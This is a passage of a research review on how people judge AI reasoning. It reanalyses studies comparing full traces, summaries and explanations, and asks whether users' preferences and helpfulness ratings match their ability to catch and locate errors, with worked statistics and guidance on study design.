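In Palod and colleagues' statistical model, people were significantly more accurate with arguments for and against than with the answer alone (p = .032). But their simpler estimate of this difference is 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The simpler estimate seems safer to rely on, because the model allows for differences between participants, which should normally widen the interval. The model shows no significant difference in accuracy between traces and arguments for and against (p = .93).

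The trace's effect may also depend on what participants already knew. When people said they couldn't solve the problem, their judgments were 46.7% accurate with the answer alone and 58.9% accurate with the trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. If this second difference held up, it would be alarming, because it would mean that traces distract people who could have judged the answer themselves. But these subgroups are even smaller, and participants sorted themselves into them.

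Other studies give little reason to expect explanations to reliably raise d′. Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 conditions in which people saw explanations, mostly highlighted words or similar examples, and found no clear overall pattern in discrimination or bias. Those explanations were much less detailed than a language model's reasoning, so the results are only a rough guide to what a trace can do.

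### Reasoning that people called helpful

Palod and colleagues asked participants about helpfulness after each judgment. Participants called 83.0% of the explanations for the answer helpful, compared with 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries, and 56.5% of the traces.

The researchers then split the judgments by this rating:

| | Helpful: accepted | Helpful: judged correctly | Unhelpful: accepted | Unhelpful: judged correctly |
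|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 86.7% | 55.8% | 35.6% | 66.7% |
| Summary | 77.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Explanation for the answer | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% | 50.9% |

People who called a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for people who called it unhelpful. But they were correct less often, 55.8% of the time compared with 66.7%. A helpful-looking trace may lead people to accept wrong answers, though these figures alone don't establish that.

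The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts. Participants called the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so a helpful rating is at best a weak sign that the answer is right. Accepting all 113 answers whose traces they called helpful would have made them correct 54.9% of the time, so their own judgment added almost nothing.

But the counts can't show that finding a trace helpful caused people to accept the answer. Participants rated helpfulness after they judged correctness. Someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong had a reason to say the trace hadn't helped, and someone who had accepted it would seem inconsistent if they called the trace useless. A visible mistake could also have produced both responses. A participant who spots a wrong integral may reject the answer and then rate the trace as unhelpful because they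 checked it well. This might explain why accuracy was higher for traces that people called unhelpful. Palod and colleagues warn against treating the higher accuracy as a sign of better reasoning.

The pattern reverses for arguments for and against an answer. People were correct 64.0% of the time when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% of the time when they didn't. Perhaps a reader who is convinced by the argument against an answer can reject the answer and still find the text helpful. But the same objection applies here, since people again gave the rating last.

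A researcher could test whether people's judgments of an answer influence their helpfulness ratings, or the reverse, by asking one group to rate helpfulness before judging the answer and a second group to rate it afterwards. If the link between ratings and judgments is much weaker when the rating comes first, much of it came from the judgment influencing the rating. Rating first might change how people read, so a third group should judge the answers without rating helpfulness.

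### Rare errors and unequal costs

Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Unlike H and F, this share depends directly on the base rate of errors. If b is the base rate,

share of accepted answers that are wrong = b(1 − H) / [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)].

When half of all answers were wrong, so were 41.9% of those people accepted with traces. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the same H and F would give .027 / (.027 + .7125), or 3.7%. The share would fall from 47.3% to 4.5% for the answer alone, and from 40.9% to 3.5% for arguments for and against. These shares would fall because 95% of the answers would be right, even though people would be no better at judging them.

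Flags would become much less reliable if only 5% of answers were wrong. In every thousand answers, trace readers would flag 23 of the 50 wrong ones and about 238 of the 950 right ones, so more than nine flags in ten would be false alarms. They would judge 73.6% of the answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer would score 95%. People would probably flag less often once they had learned that errors were rare, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital.

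Whether accepting everything is a good policy depends on what each mistake costs. Let a false alarm cost one unit, perhaps the time for a second opinion, and let a miss cost k units. With 5% of answers wrong, each thousand answers would produce:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 0 | 50k |
| Full trace | 27 | 238 | 27k + 238 |
| Arguments for and against | 23 | 307 | 23k + 307 |
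| Reject everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |

If a miss is less than about 10 times as bad as a false alarm, accepting everything does the least harm overall. Between about 10 and 19 times, the full trace is best, and between about 19 and 27 times, the arguments for and against are best. Above that, it is best to reject everything, which amounts to not using the AI. The other three displays are never the best option.

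When half the answers are wrong, however, the arguments for and against lead to less expected harm than traces as soon as accepting a wrong answer is slightly worse than rejecting a right one. A researcher who chose a display based on Palod and colleagues' experiment, where both mistakes had the same effect on payment, could therefore choose the wrong one for a ward where errors are rare or very serious. The points at which the better display changes are uncertain, because they rest on a seven-point difference in accepted wrong answers that could be chance.

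People can also respond to the stakes by moving their threshold. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how the best threshold depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. With a base rate of b, the cheapest value of c is

c = ln[(1 − b) / (b × k)] / d′.

The best c is 0 when half the answers are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad. If 5% of answers are wrong and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, someone with the trace readers' d′ of 0.57 should have a c of about 1.3, which is much more accepting than the trace readers' actual 0.39. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the best c is about −1.7, and they should flag nearly everything. The best c changes this much because the formula divides by d′, which is small here. People who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones have little reason to judge case by case. A display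 that doubled their d′ would make their judgment worth using over a much wider range of stakes.

Accounting for how much harm each kind of error does could also reverse Berger and colleagues' main recommendation. They propose that a person and an AI decide separately and that a second person break any tie. Compared with giving one person the AI's advice, this raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the weighted gain is about 8.0 points and the weighted loss about 2.7, which makes the method more accurate overall. But if following a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the method does more harm than giving one person the AI's advice.

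## Comparing what people prefer with what they catch

A researcher who has both ratings and detection scores can compare them across formats, people or single judgments, and these comparisons can give different answers even on the same data. In an invented example, four loan officers each check ten flawed arguments like the one about the applicant's job contract. Two officers see full traces and two see summaries. After each argument, they say whether it contains an error and then rate the reasoning's usefulness from 1 to 7.

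| Officer | Format | Errors caught | Average rating | Rating when caught | Rating when missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | Trace | 8 of 10 | 4.2 | 4 | 5 |
| Evans | Trace | 6 of 10 | 3.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Farah | Summary | 5 of 10 | 6.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gill | Summary | 3 of 10 | 5.7 | 5 | 6 |

Summaries got higher average usefulness ratings than traces (6.1 versus 3.8), but their readers caught fewer of the errors (40% versus 70%). A bank choosing a display needs this comparison.

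Among officers who used the same format, however, those who gave higher ratings also caught more errors. Dunn liked the traces more than Evans did and caught more errors, and Farah liked the summaries more than Gill did and also caught more. So an officer's enthusiasm alone gives the bank no reason to worry. This comparison only works within a format, because the two officers who read summaries gave higher ratings and caught fewer errors than the two who read traces. Across all four officers, ratings and errors caught therefore correlate at −.60.

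Each officer also gave higher ratings to the arguments whose errors they missed. An officer who finds a particular argument useful therefore has some reason to read it again. Palod and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they split judgments by helpfulness.

"People prefer reasoning that misleads them" could refer to any of these comparisons, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

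### What usability research found

Nielsen and Levy (1994) reviewed 57 studies of software and found that in about three-quarters of cases users preferred the system with which they performed better. *First Rule of Usability? Don't Listen to Users* (Nielsen, 2001) reports a correlation of .44 between preference and performance across 113 pairs of interfaces for the same task, and .53 in later research on websites. Preference and performance therefore shared about a fifth to a quarter of their variation. If reasoning formats behave like software, people will usually do better with the format they prefer, but with many exceptions.

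The relationship was weaker in raw data. For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the data from 386 studies and analysed 73 of the data sets. In the 39 that measured both satisfaction and how accurately or completely people did their tasks, the correlation between the two was only .16. It was fairly consistent, though, and was positive in 86% of those studies. In studies that recorded which interface people preferred, people made errors about 13% of the time with the preferred interface and 18% with the other.

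The correlation between satisfaction and task completion depends on whether researchers compare single attempts, people, or tasks. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, collected data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers and accounting software. When users rated each task right after doing it, the correlation was .42 across both single attempts and people's averages, but .68 across the averages for each task. A difficult task lowers both ratings and completion rates for most people, and averaging cancels out some of their individual differences.

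When users rated the product only once, at the end of the session, the correlation across people fell from .42 to .24. By then people may be thinking of the brand, their past experience or the last task they did. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (Raghavan and Perlman, 2000) also found that the gap between preference and performance can depend on whether people rate a system during use or afterwards. A study of AI reasoning should therefore collect a rating after every item as well as an overall rating.

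Individual judgments vary a great deal. In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro looked at 19,576 task attempts, of which 5,594 failed. Users gave the highest rating after 14% of the failures and 27% of the successes. The lowest rating was much more informative than the highest. Overall, 71% of attempts succeeded, compared with 83% of those with the highest rating and only 22% of those with the lowest.

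Sauro suggests that some people rate a failed task highly because they don't know they failed. Hornbæk and Law's data fit this explanation. In six studies that asked people how accurate they had been, the correlation between their answers and their actual accuracy was only .22, which was not distinguishable from zero.

This matters more for AI reasoning than for printers. People usually notice when they fail to load the paper, but a doctor who misses the error in step 3 of the kidney argument has no reason to lower the rating. A well-hidden error could even reverse the usual relationship between preference and performance, because more people would miss it and the argument would read more smoothly.

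Nielsen warns against asking people which design they prefer before they have tried to do anything with it, because they will judge its surface features. Bhambri and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, as they rated reasoning without having to decide whether the answer was right. Bailey argued in 1993 that preference and performance should be treated as separate goals, because users can do badly with a system they like or well with one they dislike. It makes sense to measure the two separately, even though they did not conflict in most of the studies that Hornbæk and Law analysed.

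### Fifty students and six formats

Lim and colleagues made the most direct comparison between what AI reasoning people prefer and how well they catch errors in it. They recruited students through announcements in courses that the principal investigator taught. Of the 64 who started, 50 finished in time for the analysis.

Each student worked on arithmetic, factual or logic problems. They saw three problems, each in all six formats and in random order:

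- **Standard I/O:** a direct answer, as a baseline.
- **Zero-shot CoT:** simple steps, which the model writes after the instruction "let's think step by step".
- **CoT-SC:** several separate attempts, with the answer decided by majority vote.
- **Plan-and-Solve:** a plan, followed by its execution.
- **Least-to-Most:** a series of smaller problems, solved in order.
- **Buffer of Thoughts:** a general template for that type of problem, then filled in.

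The reasoning averaged about four steps, so it was much shorter than a typical trace from a reasoning model.

One problem tested whether students understood the structure of the reasoning. They identified a change of approach in only 60% of the Plan-and-Solve traces and 64% of the Buffer of Thoughts traces, although both formats mark the change. They also disagreed about which step mattered most. Agreement ranged from .11 to .37 across the formats, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement, it would be hard to tell a doctor with little time to check only the most important step.

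Another problem tested whether students could find errors in six traces. Some traces were correct and others contained one planted error. For each trace, students chose "No error", a step number or "I cannot determine". On the remaining problem, they rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, whether they would verify it, and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

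| Format | Preferred overall | Flagged a flawed trace | Flagged a correct trace | Named the right step | Reliance (1–5) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | 3 (6%) | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 11 (22%) | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| CoT-SC | 0 (0%) | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 3.37 | 3.61 |
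| Plan-and-Solve | 13 (26%) | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 (22%) | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 (14%) | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 3.54 | 3.08 |

(The other five students saw no difference between the formats. CoT-SC has more judgments because students judged each attempt separately. The column for naming the right step includes only flawed traces in which the student picked out a step.)

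Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with a plan or smaller problems, but that simple steps are better for finding errors. They say preference "diverges sharply from behavioral accuracy". They report no significance tests, but they publish the counts, so readers can check how well the data support their conclusion.

### Does the mismatch hold up?

The 24 students who chose Plan-and-Solve or simple steps split 13 to 11. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, the split would have been at least that uneven about 84% of the time.

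The ranking also depends on the question, so even the claim that students preferred planning is uncertain. Students answered eight more specific questions at the end, such as which format made it easiest to trace the answer. Simple steps got 91 votes across these questions, Plan-and-Solve 87 and Least-to-Most 83. Simple steps also got the most votes for making errors easy to detect, with 16 against 6 for Plan-and-Solve.

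The false-alarm rates look further apart, at 7.7% for simple steps and 20.8% for Least-to-Most, but they come from only two and five false alarms. If the format had no effect, a difference at least this unlikely would still arise about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = .24). The same test gives p = .42 for simple steps against Plan-and-Solve. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a flag, so some of these false alarms may have come from students who were merely unsure, and with counts this small, one or two such answers make a big difference.

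Another weakness of the comparison with Least-to-Most is that some of the gap in false alarms could come from the problems themselves. The researchers planted errors in the factual problems only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts. If a third of the students got factual problems, about 17 of the 26 correct traces with simple steps came from those problems. The correct Least-to-Most traces came from a different mix of problems.

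Students flagged flawed traces about equally often in every format. They flagged 22 of 24 with simple steps and 23 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve, so the data don't support the claim that simple steps made errors easier to *detect*. With false alarms included, d′ was about 2.8 for simple steps and 2.6 for Plan-and-Solve, a negligible difference with so few judgments.

The difference in *localisation* is much larger. When students picked a step, they picked the right one in 21 of 22 flawed traces with simple steps and 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve (p = .004). Counting traces where they picked no step, they found the error in 21 of 24 and 12 of 24, respectively (p = .01). These tests treat the judgments as independent, although the same students used both formats. Still, the size of this gap makes it harder to dismiss than the others.

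The cause of the gap is less clear. Only six traces with simple steps and six with Plan-and-Solve contained planted errors, and on average four students judged each one. Students picked the wrong step in a Plan-and-Solve trace nine times, so two or three badly placed errors could account for most of the gap. A mistake in a plan may also reappear when the model carries the plan out, and a reader could reasonably blame either step.

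Another figure suggests a problem with the planted errors. Students who found the step with the error then chose the type of error. With simple steps, 10 of 21 got the type right, but with Plan-and-Solve none of the 12 did. That is odd, and it means either the errors in that format were unusual or the researchers' labels didn't match how readers would describe them.

Students saw the same problem six times, sometimes with a planted error and sometimes without, so they could also find errors by comparing formats. This may be one reason they flagged more than 90% of the flawed traces in every format. Random ordering prevents these comparisons from consistently favouring one format, but the high detection rates leave little room for formats to differ. They probably also overstate how well people would do with a single trace. A doctor, for example, normally gets one argument about one patient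 and has no correct version to compare it with.

Even if the gap in localisation is real, it doesn't establish a mismatch with preference. The two formats with the best localisation, Simple steps and Least-to-Most, tied for second in the vote, just behind Plan-and-Solve. Nobody chose CoT-SC, which came third for localisation. Across the six formats, preference and localisation have a weak positive correlation of .26. With only six formats, a correlation must exceed about .81 to be statistically significant, so this one isn't evidence of agreement either.

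Ratings of ease fit the performance data better. Students found simple steps the easiest format to understand, and had the best localisation and the fewest false alarms with them. They found Buffer of Thoughts the hardest, and had the worst localisation with it. Least-to-Most is an exception, with the second-lowest rating for ease but the second-best localisation. Across formats, ease correlates .48 with localisation and −.79 with false alarms. These figures are also uncertain, but they suggest that ratings and performance agree, as did Zhou and colleagues' experiment with interactive displays.

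Lim and colleagues also warn that people trusted the preferred formats without wanting to verify them. On a scale where 5 means "I would not verify it", Plan-and-Solve averaged 2.64 and simple steps 2.44. The difference is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and both averages lean toward verifying. Students gave these ratings on a problem without planted errors. A study has to collect the same ratings for flawed reasoning to show that people trust AI reasoning too much, because relying heavily on correct reasoning is not overtrust.

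The study does give good reason to test separately whether people notice an error and whether they can locate it. Students nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but with some formats they often blamed the wrong step. A doctor who did that with the kidney argument might change a true statement about creatinine and still give the fluid.

### What a claim of divergence needs

To show that preference and performance diverge, a study has to measure both in the same people, preferably on the same items. The students in Lim and colleagues' study rated one problem and looked for errors in another, so the data can't show whether they missed more errors in the traces they found easiest to understand. The students also chose their favourite format in a single vote at the end, which didn't measure how strongly they preferred it.

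The study also needs many judgments of flawed reasoning, with errors that some people catch and others miss. If nearly everyone catches every error, the study can't show that a better format helps. Sauro and Lewis's usability data had an extreme form of this problem: many users completed every task, and the correlation between completion and satisfaction could not be calculated.

The analysis has to allow for repeated judgments. Ten judgments by Dunn are less informative than one each from ten officers, because Dunn may be unusually careful. Likewise, ten officers who all judge the same argument provide little evidence about other arguments. A common solution is a mixed-effects model. For the loan officers, let p be the probability that an officer catches a particular error:

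log[p / (1 − p)] = format + a × (officer's average rating − format's average rating) + b × (this rating − officer's average rating) + officer + argument

The last two terms allow for some officers being more careful and some errors being easier to spot. The other terms separate the three comparisons. For example, Dunn's rating of 5 for one argument splits into the average for traces (3.8), the amount by which Dunn's own average exceeds it (0.4), and the amount by which this rating exceeds Dunn's average (0.8). In the invented data, the format term would be lower for summaries than for traces, a would be positive, and b would be negative. A model with only the raw rating would combine all three patterns into one number.

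The researcher also has to decide in advance what difference would matter. Suppose the bank would change its display for a gain of 10 percentage points in errors caught. The researcher can claim that officers prefer the worse format only if the study shows a clear preference for one format and a detection rate at least 10 points higher with the other. Claiming that a popular format makes no useful difference to detection requires a confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely between −10 and +10 points. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small study can produce one even when the true difference is large.

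This threshold also determines the size of the study. Suppose that officers catch 60% of errors with one format and 70% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments of flawed arguments needed for each format is roughly

n = 7.84 × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353.

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The formula assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. If each officer judges m flawed arguments and the results from the same officer correlate at ρ, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten arguments per officer and a correlation of .1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each format needs about 671 judgments, or 68 officers. The study also needs enough different arguments that one unusually easy error can't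 determine the result. Having every officer use both formats, with different arguments in each, would normally reduce the number of officers needed.

In Lim and colleagues' study, people judged 24 flawed traces in the simple-steps format and 24 in the Plan-and-Solve format. The study would have needed about 110 judgments of correct traces in each format, more than four times as many as it had, to confirm even a gap in false alarms as large as the one between simple steps and Least-to-Most. Each group in Palod and colleagues' experiment made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, four per person. With the same correlation of .1, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 percentage points, so it could easily miss the benefit of a display that helped people catch one more error in every ten.

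## Finding out what people's ratings respond to

If people rate an AI's reasoning highly but miss its errors, a researcher needs to know why before trying to fix the problem. Some loan officers may never read the argument about the job contract, while others may read it closely and find it convincing. Both groups approve the loan and may rate the reasoning 6 out of 7, but they need different kinds of help.

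To find out which feature of the reasoning affects people's ratings, researchers can change one feature at a time. A trace and its summary usually differ in length, tone and order, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. To test length, a researcher can write a short and a long version of the same argument and assign participants to them at random. A study can also test two features together, for example by writing a confident and a hesitant version at each length. Every participant then provides evidence about both features, and the researcher can see whether a confident tone does more harm in a long argument than in a short one.

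Researchers can learn more by also recording how long people spend, how confident they are and what they think as they read. Suppose two doctors accept the false third step of the kidney argument. One spends six seconds on it and reports little confidence, so he probably didn't check. The other spends two minutes and feels certain, so she probably did check but missed the mistake. If she had thought aloud, the researcher might have learned whether she misunderstood the physiology or never questioned that step.

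### The cost of checking

An older explanation, from before chatbots routinely showed their reasoning, is that checking often isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a strategic choice and not an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or work to solve the task or check the explanation. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the task alone.

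The paper describes this model in words. A simple way to write it is that people check when

B × (accuracy with checking − accuracy without checking) > cost of checking,

where B is the value of a right answer. For example, suppose that an AI finds the exit from a maze 80% of the time, that checking always reveals the right exit, and that a right answer pays 50 cents. Checking adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, so it is worth 10 cents.

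Now suppose a person values the effort of solving a large maze at 15 cents and the effort of following a route drawn by the AI at 3 cents. They check the AI's answer if they see the route and otherwise accept it without checking. If solving a small maze takes only 2 cents' worth of effort, they check the answer with or without a route. But if a right answer pays one cent, checking is worth only 0.2 cents, so they accept the AI's answer in all of these cases.

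Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. When the suggestion was wrong, the AI's route went through a wall. In the first study, 340 people saw the suggested exit either alone or with the route drawn on the maze. Showing the route made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes, but reduced it on large ones. The estimated effect for large mazes was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. These figures appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the route.

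The route helped only when it was easy to check. When the researchers wrote it out in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than when it was drawn, and about as many as with no explanation. This is discouraging for AI reasoning, which usually comes as text.

The researchers also tried a display in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them, and the blue line practically showed them where the AI had gone wrong. Marking the error in the kidney argument the same way would require already knowing that step 3 was false.

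Another study tested the effect of the reward. Its 114 participants earned one cent for each large maze they got right in half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. They relied less on wrong answers when the reward was higher. The effect was 0.93, which would make the odds of accepting a wrong answer about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents. This supports the idea that stakes matter, although a 50-cent reward is far smaller than the stakes when a patient's life is at risk.

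In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to estimate how much pay people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 19 credits more for a drawn route than for a written one, and about 17 more for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones. In the medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents. The exact amounts are doubtful because the adjustment rule printed in the paper would raise the offer for the explanation after someone chose it twice in a row, when it should lower it, though that may just be a misprint.

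Here people's preferences matched what helped them, since they valued drawn routes more than written ones and drawn routes also helped them avoid more errors. Measuring preference by what people will give up may also be more informative than asking them to rate usefulness, because they can give a high rating without giving anything up.

These results depend on explanations that are very easy to check, because anyone who looks closely can see a line cross a wall. The four steps about the kidneys are quick to read, but checking step 3 takes much of the knowledge a doctor would need to choose the treatment without help. The steps therefore lack what Fok and Weld call verifiability, and the cost account predicts that they won't help much.

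Some people may also mind the effort less than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear sign of this in large mazes. But *Graphionale* (2026) found that graphs of verbal reasoning reduced over-trust mainly in people who enjoy effortful thinking, even though they rated the graphs as less helpful.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

People may also respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants eventually agreed with it in nine of them. Their average confidence in those nine cases was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 they reported when they agreed with a correct answer.

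Participants then tried the same questions again and followed up with ChatGPT, for example by asking it to explain its answer step by step or say why it might be wrong. They kept their final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer or given more information. A doctor who asks a model to explain its advice again may likewise become more confident without learning anything new about whether the advice is right.

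The participants' comments suggested that an answer's explanation, contradictions and sources affected whether they relied on it. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until checking the sources. Others took a step-by-step layout as a sign that they were seeing how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

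Kim and colleagues then tested these features on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance. Each response was either right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Everyone saw each of the eight combinations once.

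| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rated the justification of a right answer (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rated the justification of a wrong answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Confidence after a wrong answer (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

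An explanation without sources raised the justification rating by almost three points. But explanations of right and wrong answers got practically the same rating, 5.52 and 5.51, so these ratings depended on whether there was an explanation, not on whether the answer was right. Sources made the ratings somewhat more informative, perhaps because some people found that a source contradicted the answer.

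Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers is less certain. It was 4.6 percentage points, and treating each judgment as independent gives a rough 95% interval from −2 to 11. The effect of sources is more certain. They lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, with an interval from about 3 to 17.

The questions were also unusually misleading. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and participants who saw only Theta's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Their d′ was about −0.33, which is worse than guessing. d′ rose to −0.17 with explanations and 0.15 with sources. So explanations didn't make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they did leave people more confident in wrong answers.

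Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may have helped, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to click. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Links also raised confidence in wrong answers, so fake or irrelevant links could plausibly do harm.

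Participants who thought aloud checked sources in 63.8% of the cases that had any, while those in the experiment clicked on them in only 25.8%. Thinking aloud may have made people more careful than usual, as it may have in Buçinca and colleagues' follow-up study.

Contradictions in the explanation seemed to stop some people from agreeing with wrong answers. One of Theta's responses included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the three wrong answers that had contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the nine that had consistent explanations. The difference is encouraging, but nearly 70% agreement is still very high when the text itself shows that the answer is wrong.

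However, the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, but found them in ChatGPT's responses to three of the twelve questions. The wrong answers to those questions might have been less believable even without the contradictions. To rule this out, a researcher could write consistent and contradictory explanations for the same wrong answer.

### People's estimates of their own performance

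People may also rate reasoning highly because they believe they did well with it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared people's scores with the scores they thought they had got. In the study, 559 online participants worked on ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a full reasoning trace and had to press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary with the answer. The AI models were right on five of the ten problems.

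At the end, participants estimated how many problems they had solved. The researchers promised trace and summary readers a small bonus for an accurate estimate, which gave them some reason to judge their own performance honestly.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
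| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Usefulness of the reasoning (0–100) | not asked | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

People who saw summaries solved about as many problems as those who saw only answers, but they trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more. People who saw full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either other group. Yet they rated the reasoning as no less useful than summary readers did, and reported no more workload. A researcher who collected only ratings would have missed the drop in performance.

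People's estimates were almost useless for identifying who had done well. Within each group, the correlation between people's estimates and their scores was .10 or lower, and not statistically significant. Confidence in single answers was only slightly more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It was about five to seven points higher out of 100 for right answers.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI were more confident and overestimated their scores slightly more. So asking people whether they checked the reasoning carefully is no substitute for recording what they did.

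Fernandes and colleagues conclude that full traces lead people to overestimate themselves more. People overestimated how many problems they had solved by 2.44 with traces and by 1.74 with answers alone. But the groups' average estimates were almost identical. The gap was larger with traces because people who read them solved fewer problems and didn't notice they were doing worse, not because they were more confident in themselves.

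The paper suggests that smooth, engaging text makes people feel that they understand a problem. As evidence, it reports that people who found the chatbot more interesting and enjoyable also overestimated themselves more. But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of reasoning, not how much people enjoyed the chatbot. People who think they have done well may remember the session more fondly, so overestimating themselves could have led them to rate the chatbot higher.

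It is also unclear what caused the lower scores, because the full-trace group differed from the others in several ways. Its traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, while the other groups read output from GPT-5. Trace readers also saw the reasoning before the answer. The two models scored equally on the ten problems, but they may have written in different styles, or one may have made more convincing mistakes. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because both came from GPT-5.

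The scores also combine problems that the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they don't show whether trace readers accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones. Trace readers' comments suggest that many deferred to the AI. About 35% of them described taking their answers mainly from the chatbot, compared with 28% of summary readers. About 10% of trace readers found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

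### Length

If long traces hurt performance, shorter ones might help, but an explanation can also be too short to check. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the best length between these extremes. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI responses to questions from a critical-thinking test. Eight responses were correct, and the other seven had sound reasoning followed by a wrong conclusion. The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length.

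| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a wrong response correctly | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| 95% interval | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| Judged a right response correctly | 72% | 81% | 80% |

The figures for wrong responses fit the idea that medium length is best, but they are very uncertain. Each question came with a response of only one length, so the effect of length can't be separated from the difficulty of the question. There were also only seven wrong responses across the three groups, so one unusually obvious error could have produced much of the difference.

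The errors in the responses were all in the conclusions, so a reader could find them by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning above it. That comparison wouldn't reveal the false step 3 in the kidney argument, because the conclusion follows from it. Even the "long" responses had at most 150 words, so the study can't show what happens when a trace runs to thousands of words.

### Certainty and timing

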